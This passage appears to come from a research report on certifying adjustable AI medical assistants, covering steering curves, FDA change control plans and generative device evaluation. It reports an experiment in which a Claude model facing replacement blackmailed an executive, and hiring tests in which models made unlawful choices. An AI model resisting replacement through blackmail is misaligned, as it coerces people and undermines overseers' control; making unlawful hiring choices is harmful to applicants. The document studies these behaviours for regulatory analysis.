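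Testing both ends of the range still finds the worst failure rate when there is a cliff, as long as the rate moves in only one direction. But the certified range may stop just short of the cliff. If the assistant is fine at 0.8 and fails at 0.82, a certificate that runs to 0.8 leaves almost no margin, and a small update to the model could move the cliff inside the range. A certifier can check for this by testing somewhat beyond the limits the developer requests.

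### Peaks in the middle

Testing only the lowest and highest settings is most dangerous when failures peak somewhere in between. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, ordinary steering can produce such a peak. Suppose the assistant's next word has a 90% chance of being "yes", a 9% chance of being "probably" and a 1% chance of being "ask". Each one-unit increase in the steering strength α multiplies the odds of "probably" against "yes" by 10, and the odds of "ask" against "yes" by 100.

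| α | "yes" | "probably" | "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 36% |
| 2 | 1% | 8% | 91% |

"Ask" becomes steadily more likely as the dial moves, as intended. But if the assistant must not answer "probably" to a question about drug interactions, it fails 9% of the time at one end of the dial, 32% in the middle and 8% at the other end. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in their model every token's probability has such a peak, except for the tokens that the vector pushes most strongly or most weakly. For some tokens the peak is at a negative α, outside the range of a dial that starts at 0. They also observed these peaks in real models.

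In the 35-billion-parameter model, failures peaked at intermediate strengths of the vector for eagerness to use tools, while high strengths pushed the model into a different but stable way of behaving. Reasoning effort may have produced a similar peak in the hiring experiment. Under the company policy, Gemini 2.5 Pro made unlawful choices 63.4% of the time with the least reasoning, 80.0% at low effort and 71.4% at high effort. The rise to low effort is statistically clear, but Nghiem and colleagues didn't test whether the later fall could be chance, so the peak is less certain than the rise.

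When performance peaks in the middle of a setting's range, failures are lowest there and highest at the ends. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), the accuracy of the small model Llama-3.2-1B rose smoothly with steering strength and began to fall at 0.5, the highest of six values. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that most traits were strongest at low to moderate values, while the coherence of the answers fell throughout. Tests at the ends of such curves would catch the worst failures but wouldn't reveal the best setting.

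The best setting can also differ from one use to another. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) steered specialized models using a safety direction from a general-purpose model. The highest strength they tried worked best for a coding model, whose share of insecure code fell from 18% without steering to 17%, 14% and 10% at maximum strengths of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. For a math model, the share of safe responses was 95%, 96% and 94% at the same strengths. For a medical model, it was 99% at strengths of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, which are about sixty times smaller.

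These results don't separate the effect of the domain from that of the model, because each domain had its own model. The peak in math is also weak evidence, since a difference of two percentage points on 450 questions is nine answers. The scoring method made a bigger difference than the two points in math. When the researchers removed the first words of the medical answers, which often contained the refusal, before an AI judge scored them, the share of safe responses fell from 99% to 96%.

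Whether a peak counts as a failure depends on the requirement. Raj also had the steered models write free answers, which an AI judge scored from 0 to 4 for refusal. The average was 2.25 with steering against refusal, 2.62 without steering and 2.51 with steering toward it. No steering is therefore the best of the three settings if the requirement is to refuse dangerous requests, but it may well be the worst if the requirement is to avoid needless refusals. The same vectors were selected because they changed refusal in the intended direction on multiple-choice questions, so a curve from one test format may not hold in another.

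Testing the two ends of a setting's range is therefore enough to find the worst failure rate only if failures don't peak somewhere in between. A certifier has to establish this separately for each requirement by testing intermediate settings, and the number of tests needed depends on how narrow a peak could be.

### Two dials at once

The effect of one setting can depend on the value of another. In the hiring experiment, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning effort increased unlawful choices when the prompt contained the company policy. When the prompt described only the job, the model made no unlawful choices at any of the three effort levels. A certifier who tested effort only with prompts that described the job would have concluded that the setting was harmless. With a third prompt, which contained a memo from a hiring manager, the average rate of unlawful choices fell from 51.1% to 34.4%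 as effort increased, but the drop was too inconsistent between trials to rule out chance.

For GPT-4o-mini, the effect of temperature also depended on the prompt. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the model choose unlawful questions 3 to 4 percentage points more often when the prompt listed job duties or included the manager's memo. It made no clear difference under the company policy, where the model was already choosing many unlawful questions. Temperature had little effect on most of the other models under any prompt.

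Two steering vectors can also interfere with each other. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) classifies what happens when a developer applies two personality vectors together, with each trait scored from 0 to 100. A pair is constructive if both traits still score at least 50 and neither loses more than 20 points compared with steering it alone. It is dominant if one trait persists while weakening the other, and destructive if both lose more than 20 points.

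Comparing the vectors beforehand gives only a rough idea of such effects. Raj steered one behavior while measuring another in 1,176 combinations of behaviors, models and layers. Vectors that pointed in similar directions tended to have similar effects, but the correlation was only 0.29, and the degree of similarity barely predicted the size of the effect. Steering might also weaken a separate safeguard. In the experiments on emotion vectors, strengths of 0.03 and above made Qwen2.5 models insert Chinese words into their answers, and a filter built for another language could miss those words.

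Adjusting different controls can also produce the same failure rate but reduce a model's performance by very different amounts. Gan and colleagues could reduce the coding model's insecure output to 10% by raising the steering strength to 1.6, which lowered its score on a programming test by 3 percentage points. They could also reach 10% by lowering to 0.2 the threshold at which the system treats a request as a threat, but the model then solved only 5% of the programming problems, compared with about 23% normally.

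The possible combinations of two continuous dials form a rectangle. Tests at its four corners find the highest failure rate only if the rate never peaks partway along one dial, wherever the other is set. Settings with a few named levels are easier to cover completely, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five effort levels, four prompts and three filter settings make 60 operating points.

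### From small open models to commercial ones

Most of the steering curves come from open models, many of them small, because steering requires access to a model's internal state. The method also works on commercial models. In 2024, Anthropic researchers changed the behavior of Claude 3 Sonnet by fixing the strength of individual features, which are directions in its internal state that correspond to concepts. A later Anthropic experiment used a fictional workplace in which the model learns that it is about to be replaced and that an executive is having an affair. According to the technology news site CMOtech, an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Steering with a "desperate" vector raised the rate and steering with a "calm" vector lowered it, but these results don't show how the rate changes at the settings in between.

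One model's results are a poor predictor of another's, even when both come from the same company. When the hiring prompt included an insurer's demands, 41.7% of GPT-4o-mini's choices were unlawful, compared with 0.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. Size was less informative, since Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger Sonnet 4.6, and open models covered nearly the whole range of results. Training can also change how strongly a model responds to steering. In the emotion experiments, the versions of Gemma-2 and Llama-3.2 trained on human feedback were 21% and 33% more sensitive than the originals, while the difference for Qwen2.5 was 1%.

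Even the shape of the curve doesn't transfer reliably from one model to another. In the study by Li and colleagues, reasoning effort produced an early drop in one model, a late drop in another and almost no change in a third. The amount of extra reasoning also varies. Under the company policy, high effort roughly doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning compared with low effort, but added only about 11% to Qwen3 235B's. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports almost no difference in length on arithmetic for the two models it covers, and interprets the setting as an upper limit on reasoning.

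More reasoning may also come too late to change whether a model refuses. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning largely predicted whether it would refuse.

Small open models are still useful for showing which shapes are possible. If an 8-billion-parameter model has a cliff or a peak along some dial, a certifier has good reason to look for one in a larger model with the same kind of dial. But the certifier has to measure failure rates on the exact model being certified. GPT-5.6 Sol, which has the most detailed effort curve here, is already a generation behind OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

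## Change control plans that approve updates in advance

When a developer retrains or replaces the model inside the hospital assistant, the assistant's behavior may change at every position of the caution dial. The ordinary rules often require a new filing for such an update, but a developer with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) may not need one, because FDA has already reviewed the planned changes and the tests each must pass.

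### From a proposal to a law

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on modifications to AI software proposed approving updates in advance. Developers improve such software by retraining it on new data, sometimes several times a year, and a separate application for each round would be slow for both developers and the FDA.

Congress gave the idea a legal basis on December 29, 2022, when it added section 515C (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US law on medical devices. The section covers all devices, with or without AI. A developer needs no new application for a change that is "consistent with" an approved plan. FDA may approve the plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a developer can't sell an inadequate product on the promise of improving it later. FDA can also set performance requirements for the changes and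 require the developer to notify people if the changed device doesn't work as intended.

A 510(k) applicant compares its device with an older one, called the predicate. Under another clause, only a version that FDA has cleared or approved can serve as the predicate, so a version that the developer changed under a plan is ineligible until FDA clears it in a later submission. Without this rule, a competitor could claim equivalence to software that no reviewer had examined, and a third company could then claim equivalence to the competitor's software.

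FDA issued draft guidance on change control plans for AI devices in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. FDA (2025) reissued it under the same title in August 2025. The consultancy Innolitics transcribed the December text in *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same parts, decision flowchart and six hypothetical examples in the August version. The guidance makes recommendations, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, but section 515C is binding.

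### The parts of a plan

One of FDA's examples is software for intensive care units. It reads signals such as blood pressure and blood oxygen from a bedside monitor and sounds an alarm when an AI model detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The developer wants to retrain the model on more data so it raises fewer false alarms. FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose that the original model detects 90% of unstable patients and that the plan allows that rate to fall by at most 3 percentage points.

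The plan's description of modifications sets out this change and the reason for it. It also states how often the developer expects to update the model, whether every hospital will receive the same version, and whether software or people will carry out the update. Under FDA's 2024 guidance, changes that may qualify include retraining a model to improve its measured performance, accepting the same type of input from new equipment, and adapting the device to a subgroup of its original patients for whom more data have become available.

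The modification protocol has four components, which set out how the developer will make and test each change. The data management component covers where new recordings will come from and how clinicians will determine which patients became unstable. It must also keep the test data away from the people training the model. The test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data, because a model can learn practices specific to one hospital and perform worse at another.

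For retraining, the developer states which parts of the model may change and what triggers a new round, such as a set amount of new data or a drift in patients' readings. The protocol also covers overfitting, where a model fits its training cases so closely that it does worse on new ones.

The performance evaluation component sets the measurements, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance. FDA wants the developer to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The comparison with the original prevents a slow decline. If each update were compared only with the version before it and could lose 3 percentage points of sensitivity, five updates could reduce the monitor's sensitivity from 90% to 75% without any of them failing a test.

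The update procedures cover how the developer will deliver the new version, revise the labeling, inform users and watch for problems afterward. They may include criteria for returning to the previous version. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that the final guidance replaced the draft's "real-world monitoring" with the broader "post-market surveillance plans and procedures", which seems to call for a more formal approach.

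In the third part of the plan, the impact assessment, the developer weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. For example, if the plan also let the monitor accept a new type of oxygen sensor, the developer would have to consider whether a model retrained on the old sensor's readings still works with the new one. FDA suggests a table that links every planned change to the methods that support it, so that a reviewer can check that each change has a test.

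### One update from test to release

Suppose the developer retrains the monitor's model and tests it on 1,000 episodes of instability. The model detects 890 of them, or 89%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 87.1% to 90.9%. If the original sensitivity of 90% is treated as exact, the limit is 87%, and the whole interval lies above it. The update passes if false alarms have also fallen significantly. With 445 detections in 500 episodes, the sensitivity would still be 89%, but the interval would start at about 86.3% and the update would fail.

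Once an update passes, the developer updates the labeling, informs the hospitals and documents the change in its quality system, the procedures it follows to design and make its products. It then releases the new version without a filing.

If a change fails testing, the developer has to record the result and keep the change out of the device, unless the failure is resolvable. Baumhardt points out that this exception is a clarification in the final guidance. A developer may test again if a root cause analysis shows that the failure was unrelated to specific aspects of the plan. A corrupted file of test recordings might justify a retest, but a model that misses too many patients would not.

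The exception is sensible, but it needs strict limits. If an unacceptable update had a 2.5% chance of passing any one test, ten independent attempts would give it a 22% chance of passing at least once. Reusing the same test data is also risky, because the developer gradually learns what is in it. In its 2024 text, FDA asks developers how they will guard against this.

A developer that releases the failed version anyway departs from the plan, which FDA says would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that a company may not ship in interstate commerce. The agency can seek a seizure or an injunction. The developer can instead lawfully keep the old version on the market, or file a new submission for the changed device, a revised plan, or both.

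The outcome of FDA's flowchart depends on whether the plan lists the change and whether the developer followed the protocol. As the agency's examples illustrate, good results can't make up for an unlisted change or a departure from the protocol.

| Hypothetical change | Listed in the plan? | Protocol followed? | New submission needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained monitor raises fewer false alarms and keeps its sensitivity | Yes | Yes | No |
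| Retrained monitor can also predict instability before it begins, and the developer wants to claim this | No | No methods specified | Yes |
| Skin-lesion software runs on two more smartphones that meet the plan's camera specifications | Yes | Yes | No |
| Skin-lesion software accepts images from a heat-sensing camera | No | No methods specified | Yes |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings improves for a subgroup of patients, but the developer had to use a different reference standard | Yes | No | Yes |

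In the ventilator case, the developer may have had a good reason to establish the correct answers another way. But FDA agreed to a particular test, and passing a different one doesn't provide the evidence it accepted. A listed change that departs from the protocol very probably needs a filing, because a plan contains only changes that would have needed one without the plan. An unlisted change may not need a filing, since the developer applies the ordinary rules and small changes may fall below their threshold.

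### Local and automatic changes

A global change puts the same new version on every device in use. With a local change, also called a local adaptation, the developer modifies devices differently for particular hospitals or patients. In the ventilator example, the developer plans to improve the recommendations for patients with a certain condition and installs the retrained model only at the sites where it applies. A plan that includes local changes has to describe which local conditions justify them, and the labeling at each site has to describe the version used there.

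Local changes could solve the problem of the mammography algorithm whose best threshold was 16 on one maker's machine and 37 on another's. The developer could list calibration to each machine as a planned change, specify how many local images it needs and what results the calibration must achieve, and then set and test each clinic's own threshold accordingly.

Changes can also be manual or automatic. A manual change involves a person who acts, reviews or decides at some step. Software makes an automatic change by itself, as when an adaptive algorithm learns from the patients it monitors. FDA says it will consider plans for automatic changes, but it regards them as more complex and encourages developers to discuss them with the agency before applying. It also suggests that developers "clearly establish boundaries or guardrails" for the range of automatic updates.

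The guidance lets developers choose the form of these boundaries. For the intensive care monitor, a plan might let the software adjust its own alarm threshold at each hospital, but only between 0.4 and 0.6, and require it to return to 0.5 if its measured sensitivity dropped below 87%. Such a boundary resembles a certified range. FDA would be approving settings that no device had yet used, based on evidence about the limits and the checks. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

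### Why FDA wants plans to be short and specific

*FDA official discusses use cases, limits for device PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports advice from Jessica Paulsen, then an associate director for digital health at the FDA. Paulsen recommended that a plan include a "handful" of specific changes and warned against broad categories and a "laundry list" of possibilities. Each plan can also cover only one device, not a whole class of devices.

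FDA has to conclude that the device would remain safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to its predicate, with each listed change. But if a developer can apply each change independently, five changes allow 32 versions of the device and ten allow 1,024. Reviewers can't study that many combinations, so they depend on the impact assessment to identify the changes that might interact.

Specificity matters because a vague goal such as "improving the algorithm" gives no criterion for testing whether the developer has succeeded. If the plan instead proposes fewer false alarms with a loss of at most 3 percentage points in sensitivity, a reviewer can judge in advance whether that would be acceptable.

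Planned changes must also stay within the device's intended use. A new purpose brings risks that the original testing didn't address, and a 510(k) device needs the same intended use as its predicate. In another of FDA's examples, the developer of the skin-lesion software wants to offer it directly to patients instead of primary care providers. The software would analyze lesions the same way, but patients would receive advice about seeing a dermatologist without a clinician in between, so FDA would require a new submission.

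The agency is slightly more flexible about the indications for use, which specify the patients and conditions a device is for. It may accept certain changes to them, such as naming an additional device that works with the software. The hospital assistant's plan could probably cover retraining it to recognize more descriptions of a stroke, but almost certainly couldn't cover letting it prescribe drugs.

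These limits make a plan most useful to a developer that already knows what its next versions will look like. Most changes to the plan need a new submission. Preparing a plan also takes time, and Cassie Scherer, a regulatory executive at the device maker Medtronic, told the same conference that a company might drop a troublesome plan at the last minute to get its device cleared. FDA's guidance allows the agency to authorize a device after the developer withdraws the plan.

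### How many devices have plans

Few developers have used the option so far. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. But some developers without a plan may not have intended any change large enough to need one.

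The number of devices with change control plans has risen since the final guidance. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a 2026 review, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans in FDA's data through April 2026, including 22 that FDA cleared in 2025. Most of the planned changes involved developers retraining their own products on new data, making them compatible with more equipment or optimizing their algorithms.

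The public can't always see what a plan allows. Dabek and colleagues looked for a list of modifications, a protocol, a plan for notifying users and an impact assessment, and found all four for 72% of the devices with plans. Among devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to the labeling or instructions, and 33% used messages in the product's interface. In the radiology review, documentation scores ranged from 0 to 8 on an 8-point scale and averaged 5. For 9 of the 34 devices, FDA's public database and the device's own summary disagreed, and the reviewers had to resolve the differences by hand.

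The radiology review also found that the public summaries described neither continuous performance monitoring nor predefined levels of drift that would trigger retraining. The plans may contain both, since developers can withhold confidential details from the summaries. But a hospital reading a summary wouldn't know how bad the software's performance has to get before the developer acts.

Counts of authorized plans also don't show how often developers carry out the changes. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* documents one such change, an update to Fibresolve, a tool for diagnosing idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs with no known cause). FDA had authorized the plan for the update along with the original device. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on a locked test set that shared no patients with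 the training data. Before release, the developer also had to confirm that the new version was not inferior to the old one in patient subgroups. The update followed the procedure FDA describes, and the algorithm was fixed both before and after it.

### The international principles

Regulators outside the United States are adopting the idea at different speeds. The US, Canadian and UK agencies agreed on five guiding principles for devices that use machine learning, which the UK's MHRA published as *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, followed with a document for all medical device software. IMDRF members can apply the document within their own laws, but it creates no legal requirements.

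IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) sets out five principles. Plans should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence and transparent to users, and developers should manage them over the product's whole life, using new data and user feedback. The structure is close to FDA's, with a description of changes, a change plan and an impact assessment. Changes must again stay within the original intended use.

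FDA suggests boundaries for automatic updates, while the IMDRF document asks developers to set them for the range of all proposed changes. It also asks for acceptance criteria that are quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. A certifier could apply the same standard to the limits of a dial.

IMDRF also defines manual changes more broadly, as changes that can involve input or decisions by a user, a health institution or a patient, as well as by the developer. For local adaptations, a plan may describe how the developer and the hospital will work together. IMDRF cautions that developers need to consider how local and global changes interact, and that some countries may not allow changes for a single institution or patient. It also expects regulators to find proposals for site-specific changes difficult while such proposals are still new.

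Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) notes that the IMDRF guidance covers only software, that FDA's guidance on plans for devices without AI was still a draft, and that Australia had also issued a draft. A developer selling the same assistant in several countries may therefore be free to make an update in one country but need a new application in another.

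### Plans and dials

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) governs changes that the developer makes and validates. When a hospital moves the assistant's caution dial from 0.5 to 0.7, the change takes effect at once and nobody runs a new test. The developer, not the hospital, agreed to the plan. None of FDA's six examples involves a hospital adjusting the behavior of the AI itself.

A developer could try to cover the dial in a change control plan by listing "set caution to 0.7" as a local, manual change. IMDRF's wording leaves room for the hospital to take part in that decision, but the developer would still have to complete the protocol before the hospital could use the setting. This would work for a threshold that a clinic sets once, when it installs a new machine. The physiotherapy practice, however, might want to lower the dial every Friday because messages referred that day wait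 until Monday, and completing the protocol each time would be impractical.

The developer could instead test the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8 before applying, so that hospitals could set the dial anywhere within it. The PCCP would then add little, because PCCPs are for changes that would otherwise require a new submission. If FDA authorized the assistant on the basis that it meets its requirements throughout the range, a hospital that chose 0.7 would be using the device as authorized. The evidence for the range therefore belongs in the original application, and a PCCP can't substitute for it.

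A plan is useful when the developer wants to change the range of settings or the model. It could list extending the upper limit from 0.8 to 0.9, along with the maximum failure rates allowed for the assistant at the new settings. It could also list retraining, but then the protocol has to account for the different settings deployers can choose. Suppose the requirement is a failure rate of at most 2%, and the developer tests the old and new versions at three settings.

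| Caution setting | Failure rate before the update | Failure rate after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

A developer that tested only the default setting of 0.5 would see the failure rate fall by half and release the update. The transplant clinic's system, set at 0.8, would then fail four times as often as before, even though nobody there had changed the setting. To prevent this, the developer would have to compare the new version with both the original and the most recent one across the whole certified range.

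The clinic would also need to know whether a setting of 0.8 still means the same degree of caution. FDA's 2024 text includes a question for developers about whether users will be able to review the new labeling before an update or opt out of the update. For a hospital that chose its setting based on the old version's behavior, that option could be more useful than a release note that arrives after the change.

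## Adaptive and generative medical devices

A change control plan can cover medical software that learns in use, and device law applies to generative medical software just as it does to any other. FDA has authorized very little software of either kind, and its first detailed ideas for evaluating generative devices date only from August 2026.

### The record on adaptive devices

In November 2024, the FDA official Jessica Paulsen told the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee that FDA hadn't yet authorized any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported. Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, also says FDA had authorized none as of that month. FDA has authorized many more AI devices since, so this may no longer be true in late 2026.

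A device isn't necessarily adaptive just because its developer describes it as "self-updating." If the developer retrains the software elsewhere and then sends hospitals the new version, as with Fibresolve, the device is still locked between releases, however frequent they are. Therefore, not all of the 43 AI devices with plans that Dabek and colleagues counted are adaptive.

### Whether FDA has authorized a generative device

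On June 25, 2026, UpDoc announced that FDA had cleared what it calls the first medical software with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The product appears to be an insulin app for adults with type 2 diabetes that FDA cleared on December 23, 2025. Yet later in 2026, Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, told MedTech Dive that FDA had not authorized any generative AI device.

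Both statements can be true, depending on what counts as a generative device. DataGuidance reports that the definition from the 2024 advisory committee meeting covers devices where generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". UpDoc's main output is an insulin dose. The patient reports blood glucose readings by voice, chat or keypad, and a separate program, rather than the language model, calculates the next dose from rules that a clinician has set. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* describes this program as a locked, deterministic algorithm and says that the language model handles the conversation. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the app lists a "Conversation Service" but does not mention generative AI or a language model.

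That explanation is an inference, because FDA's clearance documents don't discuss the question. It is also debatable, since the conversation collects the readings and delivers the instructions, which seems fairly integral to how the app works. The record does show that FDA has cleared a device whose developer says it uses language models, while the government maintains that it has authorized no generative device. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* adds that the conversational part did not force UpDoc to use the De Novo route, which is for devices without a predicate. FDA found the app equivalent to an older insulin dose calculator, the d-Nav System.

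Keeping the language model out of the dose calculation limits the harm it can do, but the model can still affect the dose. If a patient says "two forty" and the app records 140, the algorithm will calculate the dose from the wrong reading. UpDoc's PCCP allows new input methods such as voice commands, but requires data from alternative sources to match manually entered values exactly. The company did usability, software and cybersecurity testing before clearance, but no clinical testing.

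UpDoc also has settings that deployers can adjust. Clinicians choose the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting doses. By default, one adjustment can change a dose by at most 20%, so a 30-unit dose could change to anything from 24 to 36 units. The clinician can specify a different limit, according to the company's summary in FDA's clearance documents. In the d-Nav System, 20% was the maximum, not a default, except that one type of treatment plan allowed somewhat larger increases.

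FDA has already cleared a device that deployers can adjust by degrees. Its developer, UpDoc, can check the dosing rules with ordinary software tests because the same readings and settings always give the same dose. The device's predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets UpDoc change the maximum dose that clinicians can configure, but each update must keep the dosing logic deterministic and pass 100% of its tests. The developer of the hospital assistant couldn't promise this for free-text answers to patients.

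Some generative health products reach patients without FDA authorization. FDA's TEMPO pilot program exempts companies from premarket authorization requirements while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. Dexcom added generative wellness advice to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 and said the feature needed no premarket submission. FDA has given breakthrough designation to a few generative tools, including two that interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiology report, but the designation doesn't permit their sale.

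### The August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither guidance nor policy. It contains 26 questions, imposes no requirements and doesn't address whether FDA already has the legal authority for the approaches it describes. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm points out that FDA followed its 2019 paper on AI software with an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance only years later. In the meantime, FDA made policy through individual decisions, including the first change control plans as early as 2020.

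Reviewers of ordinary software have relied on tests of a representative sample of inputs and outputs. According to FDA's paper, the range of inputs and outputs for generative devices "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). FDA's alternative is based on how medicine assesses doctors. Examiners can't watch a trainee treat every disease, so they test knowledge and judgment and then supervise the trainee's practice.

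### The risk grid

How much evidence FDA would want for a function depends on where it falls on a grid of independence and potential harm. In order of increasing independence, a function can give information without directing anyone, direct someone to act, act under a clinician's supervision, or act autonomously. The potential harm from relying on a wrong output ranges from limited to severe.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes several of FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid, while telling a person with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting orders for clot-dissolving stroke treatment.

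Adding "talk to your doctor" to advice that still directs the patient wouldn't make a function count as less risky. The same output may count as riskier when it goes to a patient, who often can't check it, than when it goes to a clinician. FDA would also look at whole conversations, since they can start with general information and drift into instructions for the patient.

Adjusting a dial could move a device around this grid. With its caution set near 1, the hospital assistant tells the patient with the sore knee that a nurse will reply. Near 0, it tells the patient to take the ibuprofen, which is a direct instruction with potentially severe consequences. A developer that lets hospitals choose the setting would presumably have to place the assistant on the grid according to the riskiest available setting. A more cautious setting can sometimes be riskier, because sending more messages to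 a nurse can overload the queue and delay care for a stroke patient.

Covington points out that developers can't tell from the grid whether a function counts as a medical device, how the grid's regions correspond to the three existing device risk classes, or how much evidence each region would require.

### Benchmarking and clinical confirmation

Evaluation before approval would have two parts. The first is benchmarking, which means large-scale testing outside patient care with well-defined, reusable tests. FDA proposes ten elements, and a developer would use those that fit the device's purpose and risk. Innolitics summarizes what each would examine.

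| Area | Element | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies | Time taken to escalate, false reassurance, and both too little and too much escalation |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and to drift in long conversations; excessive refusal also fails |
| Safety | Uncertainty and deferral | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
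| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, and settling on an explanation too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain wording, empathy, coercive language, users' overreliance |
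| Generalizability | Reliability | Repeated runs, rephrased questions, reordered inputs, long conversations |
| Generalizability | Performance in subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, levels of literacy |
| Agentic devices only | Acting in several steps | Planning within safe limits, noticing tool errors, human checks before irreversible actions |

The developer would fix the methods and passing scores in advance. FDA would require whoever judged the answers, whether a person or a language model, to be independent of both the device's developer and the model's developer. Public test sets have known weaknesses. The model may have seen the questions during training, scores may already be near the maximum, and the cases may not represent the device's patients. WSGR, another law firm, notes that FDA asks whether qualified outside organizations could keep hidden test sets or do part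 of the testing.

Good benchmark results may not carry over to real care, so the second part is clinical confirmation, in one of five forms. The developer of the hospital assistant could run it on messages that patients sent last year (retrospective evaluation), or run it alongside the nurses with its answers hidden (shadow deployment). It could hire trained actors to play patients (standardized patient interactions) or ask clinicians to assess how the assistant handled real cases (clinician adjudication). The most rigorous form is a prospective study, which follows patients as the device is used in their care, though FDA might not require one in every case.

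Many medical questions have no single correct answer, so FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. It also asks whether the comparison should sometimes be with the care a patient would get without the device, which would differ between deployers. Without the assistant, a patient with a question on a Friday evening would wait until Monday for an answer at the rural physiotherapy practice but would get a nurse's reply that night at the transplant clinic.

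### A device "as configured"

FDA would evaluate the final device that users see, "as configured and intended to be deployed for real-world use", rather than the foundation model (a general-purpose model that other companies build products on) by itself.

This addresses a weakness in testing only the model. WSGR notes that prompts, retrieved documents, guardrails, workflow and the user interface can all change how the product performs. In the hiring experiment, adding a company policy to the prompt turned Gemini 2.5 Pro from a lawful assistant into a mostly unlawful one, and an approval of the model alone would have covered both configurations.

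The wording is much less clear for a product with many configurations. If "as configured" refers to the developer's default, tests of the assistant at 0.5 would provide no direct evidence about the transplant clinic's 0.8 or the physiotherapy practice's 0.3. If it refers to each hospital's own choice, then 200 hospitals could have 200 final devices, and some of those would change again the following week. Under a third reading, every setting the developer offers is part of the device, so the developer has to show that the device meets its requirements throughout the range.

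The third reading fits the words best, because a developer that includes an adjustable setting intends deployers to use it. It also matches the rule that a product's design can be evidence of its intended use. But none of the ten benchmarking elements, as Innolitics lists them, covers settings that deployers can change. The reliability element comes closest, but it varies the questions and their order while the configuration stays the same.

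*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) criticizes FDA's paper for not explaining how developers should write design requirements for generative devices, which FDA acknowledges give varied outputs and may undergo continuous adjustment. Acceptance criteria should follow from a product's design requirements, and Lenz suggests addressing those requirements before any discussion of risk or testing.

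For an adjustable device, the requirements would have to state which limits apply at every setting. The emergency element offers a way to do this, since both missed and needless escalations count as failures. Suppose the assistant may miss at most 1% of emergencies and escalate at most 10% of routine messages. If it exceeded the first limit only at settings below 0.2 and the second only at settings above 0.8, the certified range would be 0.2 to 0.8.

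Some forms of clinical confirmation are easier to repeat at several settings than others. Running the same thousand old messages at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 takes little more work than running them once. Shadow deployment allows the same comparison, because no patient sees the answers. Neither works well for longer conversations, where the patient's second message depends on the assistant's first reply. Actors can respond to what the assistant writes, but repeating their sessions at every setting would be expensive. Simulated patients would be cheaper. FDA considers virtual patients as a source of test data, but it asks how developers should account for the differences between synthetic and real data.

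### A master file for foundation models

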